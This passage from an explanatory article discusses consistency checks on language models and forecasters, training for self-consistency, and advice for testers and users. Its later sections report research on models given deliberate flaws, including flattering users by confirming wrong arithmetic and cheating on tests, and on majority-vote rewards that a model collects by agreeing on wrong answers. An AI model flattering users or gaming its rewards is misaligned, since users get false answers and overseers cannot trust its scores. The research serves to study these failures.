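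Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A program that deliberately looked for failures found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling did. Passing a random set of checks is therefore weak evidence that no serious errors remain.

They found similar problems in language models of the time. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 to decide whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, it refused bail at first but granted it after they made the suspect's criminal record worse. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite should have added up to 1, but the total was off by more than 0.2 in 10.9% of cases. When GPT-4 was told to work out the opposite question and answer both questions, this fell to 2.9%. But large differences between its answers to reworded versions of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3% of cases, and large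 violations of Bayes' rule rose from 58.8% to 68.6%. Those increases could be due to chance, since they come from 104 and 51 sets of questions respectively, but there was no sign that fixing one kind of inconsistency fixed the others.

In a follow-up, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether such checks can show, before the events happen, which forecasters will be accurate. They applied ten rules to forecasters built on eight models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview. The most useful rule was that the chance of A times the chance of B given A must equal the chance of both A and B. Violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error on questions from prediction websites and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. For the negation rule, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36.

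The 0.92 correlation is the highest of 40, so some of it is probably luck. Better models also tend to be more coherent and more accurate. Still, errors on MMLU, a general benchmark, correlated with forecasting error at only 0.55 and 0.38, so the best rule seems to have added information that a general test score lacked.

Paleka and colleagues then adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to obey particular rules. The forecasts became more coherent on those rules, but they did not reliably become more accurate or more coherent on other rules. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything would pass several of the checks without knowing anything. Later work has extended this approach to newer models, including Potash's tests, in which probability residuals tracked errors.

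### Training models to agree with themselves

Developers could also train models to give the same answer to every wording of a question. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to reword questions in ways that keep their meaning but lead another model to answer wrongly. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on such rewordings and tested it on eight new rewordings of each question.

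| SimpleQuestions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right in every wording | 6.1% | 16.9% |
| Average over wordings | 21.2% | 26.4% |
| Right in at least one wording | 38.3% | 35.4% |

The reliability gap shrank from 32 to 19 points, mainly because the model more often answered correctly in every wording. The training questions came from the same dataset, but a similar, smaller improvement appeared on a different one. Yu and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

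This is good for users, but it could make agreement between answers a less useful sign that they are true. The share of questions that the model got wrong in every wording rose from 61.7% to 64.6%. Users would see whether the answers matched, but Yu and colleagues do not report how often those wrong answers did.

The effect on users depends on whether training stabilizes right answers more than wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and that 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones stay the same on a repeat test. An answer that stays the same then has an 84% chance of being right. If training raises those rates to 98% and 80%, the chance falls to 74%, only slightly above the 70% for an untested answer.

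Directly rewarding a model for agreeing with itself is riskier. In one method, researchers sample many answers to a question, treat the most common one as correct, and reward the model for matching it. If a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, the most common of 15 answers will be wrong 79% of the time, so training would usually strengthen the mistake. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) notes that the right answer can disappear from the samples early in training, so even a perfect checker could no longer pick it out.

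In an extreme case described in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a model gave almost the same final answer to every question after extended training of this kind, and its accuracy collapsed. In a similar example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), the small model Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a problem about a spinning wheel, and received the full reward both times because all its samples agreed.

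Less extreme training can cause a milder version of this problem. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's answers to competition problems converged faster when the reward was based on majority votes rather than the true answers, but its accuracy did not improve to match. Researchers have tried several safeguards, such as intervening when right answers start to disappear. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that the reward still depends on the model's own answers, so their agreement does not independently guarantee that they are correct.

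Training for consistency can reinforce behavioral flaws as well as false answers. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven training methods to 108 models that they had deliberately given flaws. Some of these models confirmed users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems. All seven methods worsened this flaw more often than they reduced it, but most methods reduced cheating on tests and broadly harmful behavior more often than they increased them. Africa and Mani suggest that such training tends to remove flaws that appear only occasionally and reinforce stable ones. Their experiments also indicate that much of the improvement came from retraining the models on their own outputs, whether or not the researchers had selected those outputs for consistency.

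### What test makers can report

Benchmark publishers could report the share of questions a model answers correctly in every wording, next to the usual score. On SimpleQA, requiring this cut GPT-4.1's score by about a third. Testing each question in its original form and eight rewordings takes nine times as many queries as an ordinary test. Publishers should also state how many wordings they used, so that readers can compare results.

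They could also report how often stable answers are right. Users would then know how much to trust agreement for a particular model and subject, since its reliability varied widely in the C3 tests. Wu and colleagues found that their estimates settled after about 20 samples, so each question needs roughly 20 queries.

If developers have trained a model for consistency, testers should use kinds of checks that the training did not include, because improvements on one check did not reliably carry over to others. Checking an event against its opposite takes two queries, and checking how two events combine takes three or four.

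### What users can do

| Method | Extra queries | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question in new conversations, with other wording or an unrelated sentence in front | 5 or more | Answers that change easily | Errors the model repeats |
| Ask a related question that limits the possible answers | 1 to 3 | Contradictions | Errors that fit together |
| Ask a model from another company | 1 | Errors specific to one model | Errors that both models make |
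| Check a reliable source or run the calculation | None | Stable errors | Errors in the source or the setup |

A few repeats are a much weaker check than the 60 answers in the C3 tests. If a model gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time, five repeats will all give that answer about a third of the time. A model can also change an answer that was right. Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5 answered at least one of five difficult rewordings wrongly for 26% of the SimpleQuestions items it had originally got right, so rejecting every answer that changed would throw away many correct ones.

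Asking related questions is often a better use of the same effort. Someone who asks for the total cost of a project can also ask for the cost of each part in separate conversations and add up the answers. If the sum doesn't match the total, at least one figure is wrong. Asking everything in one conversation could hide the mismatch, as it did with GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts.

For a drug dose or a legal deadline, users should go straight to a reliable source, since asking the model repeatedly won't reveal an error it makes every time.
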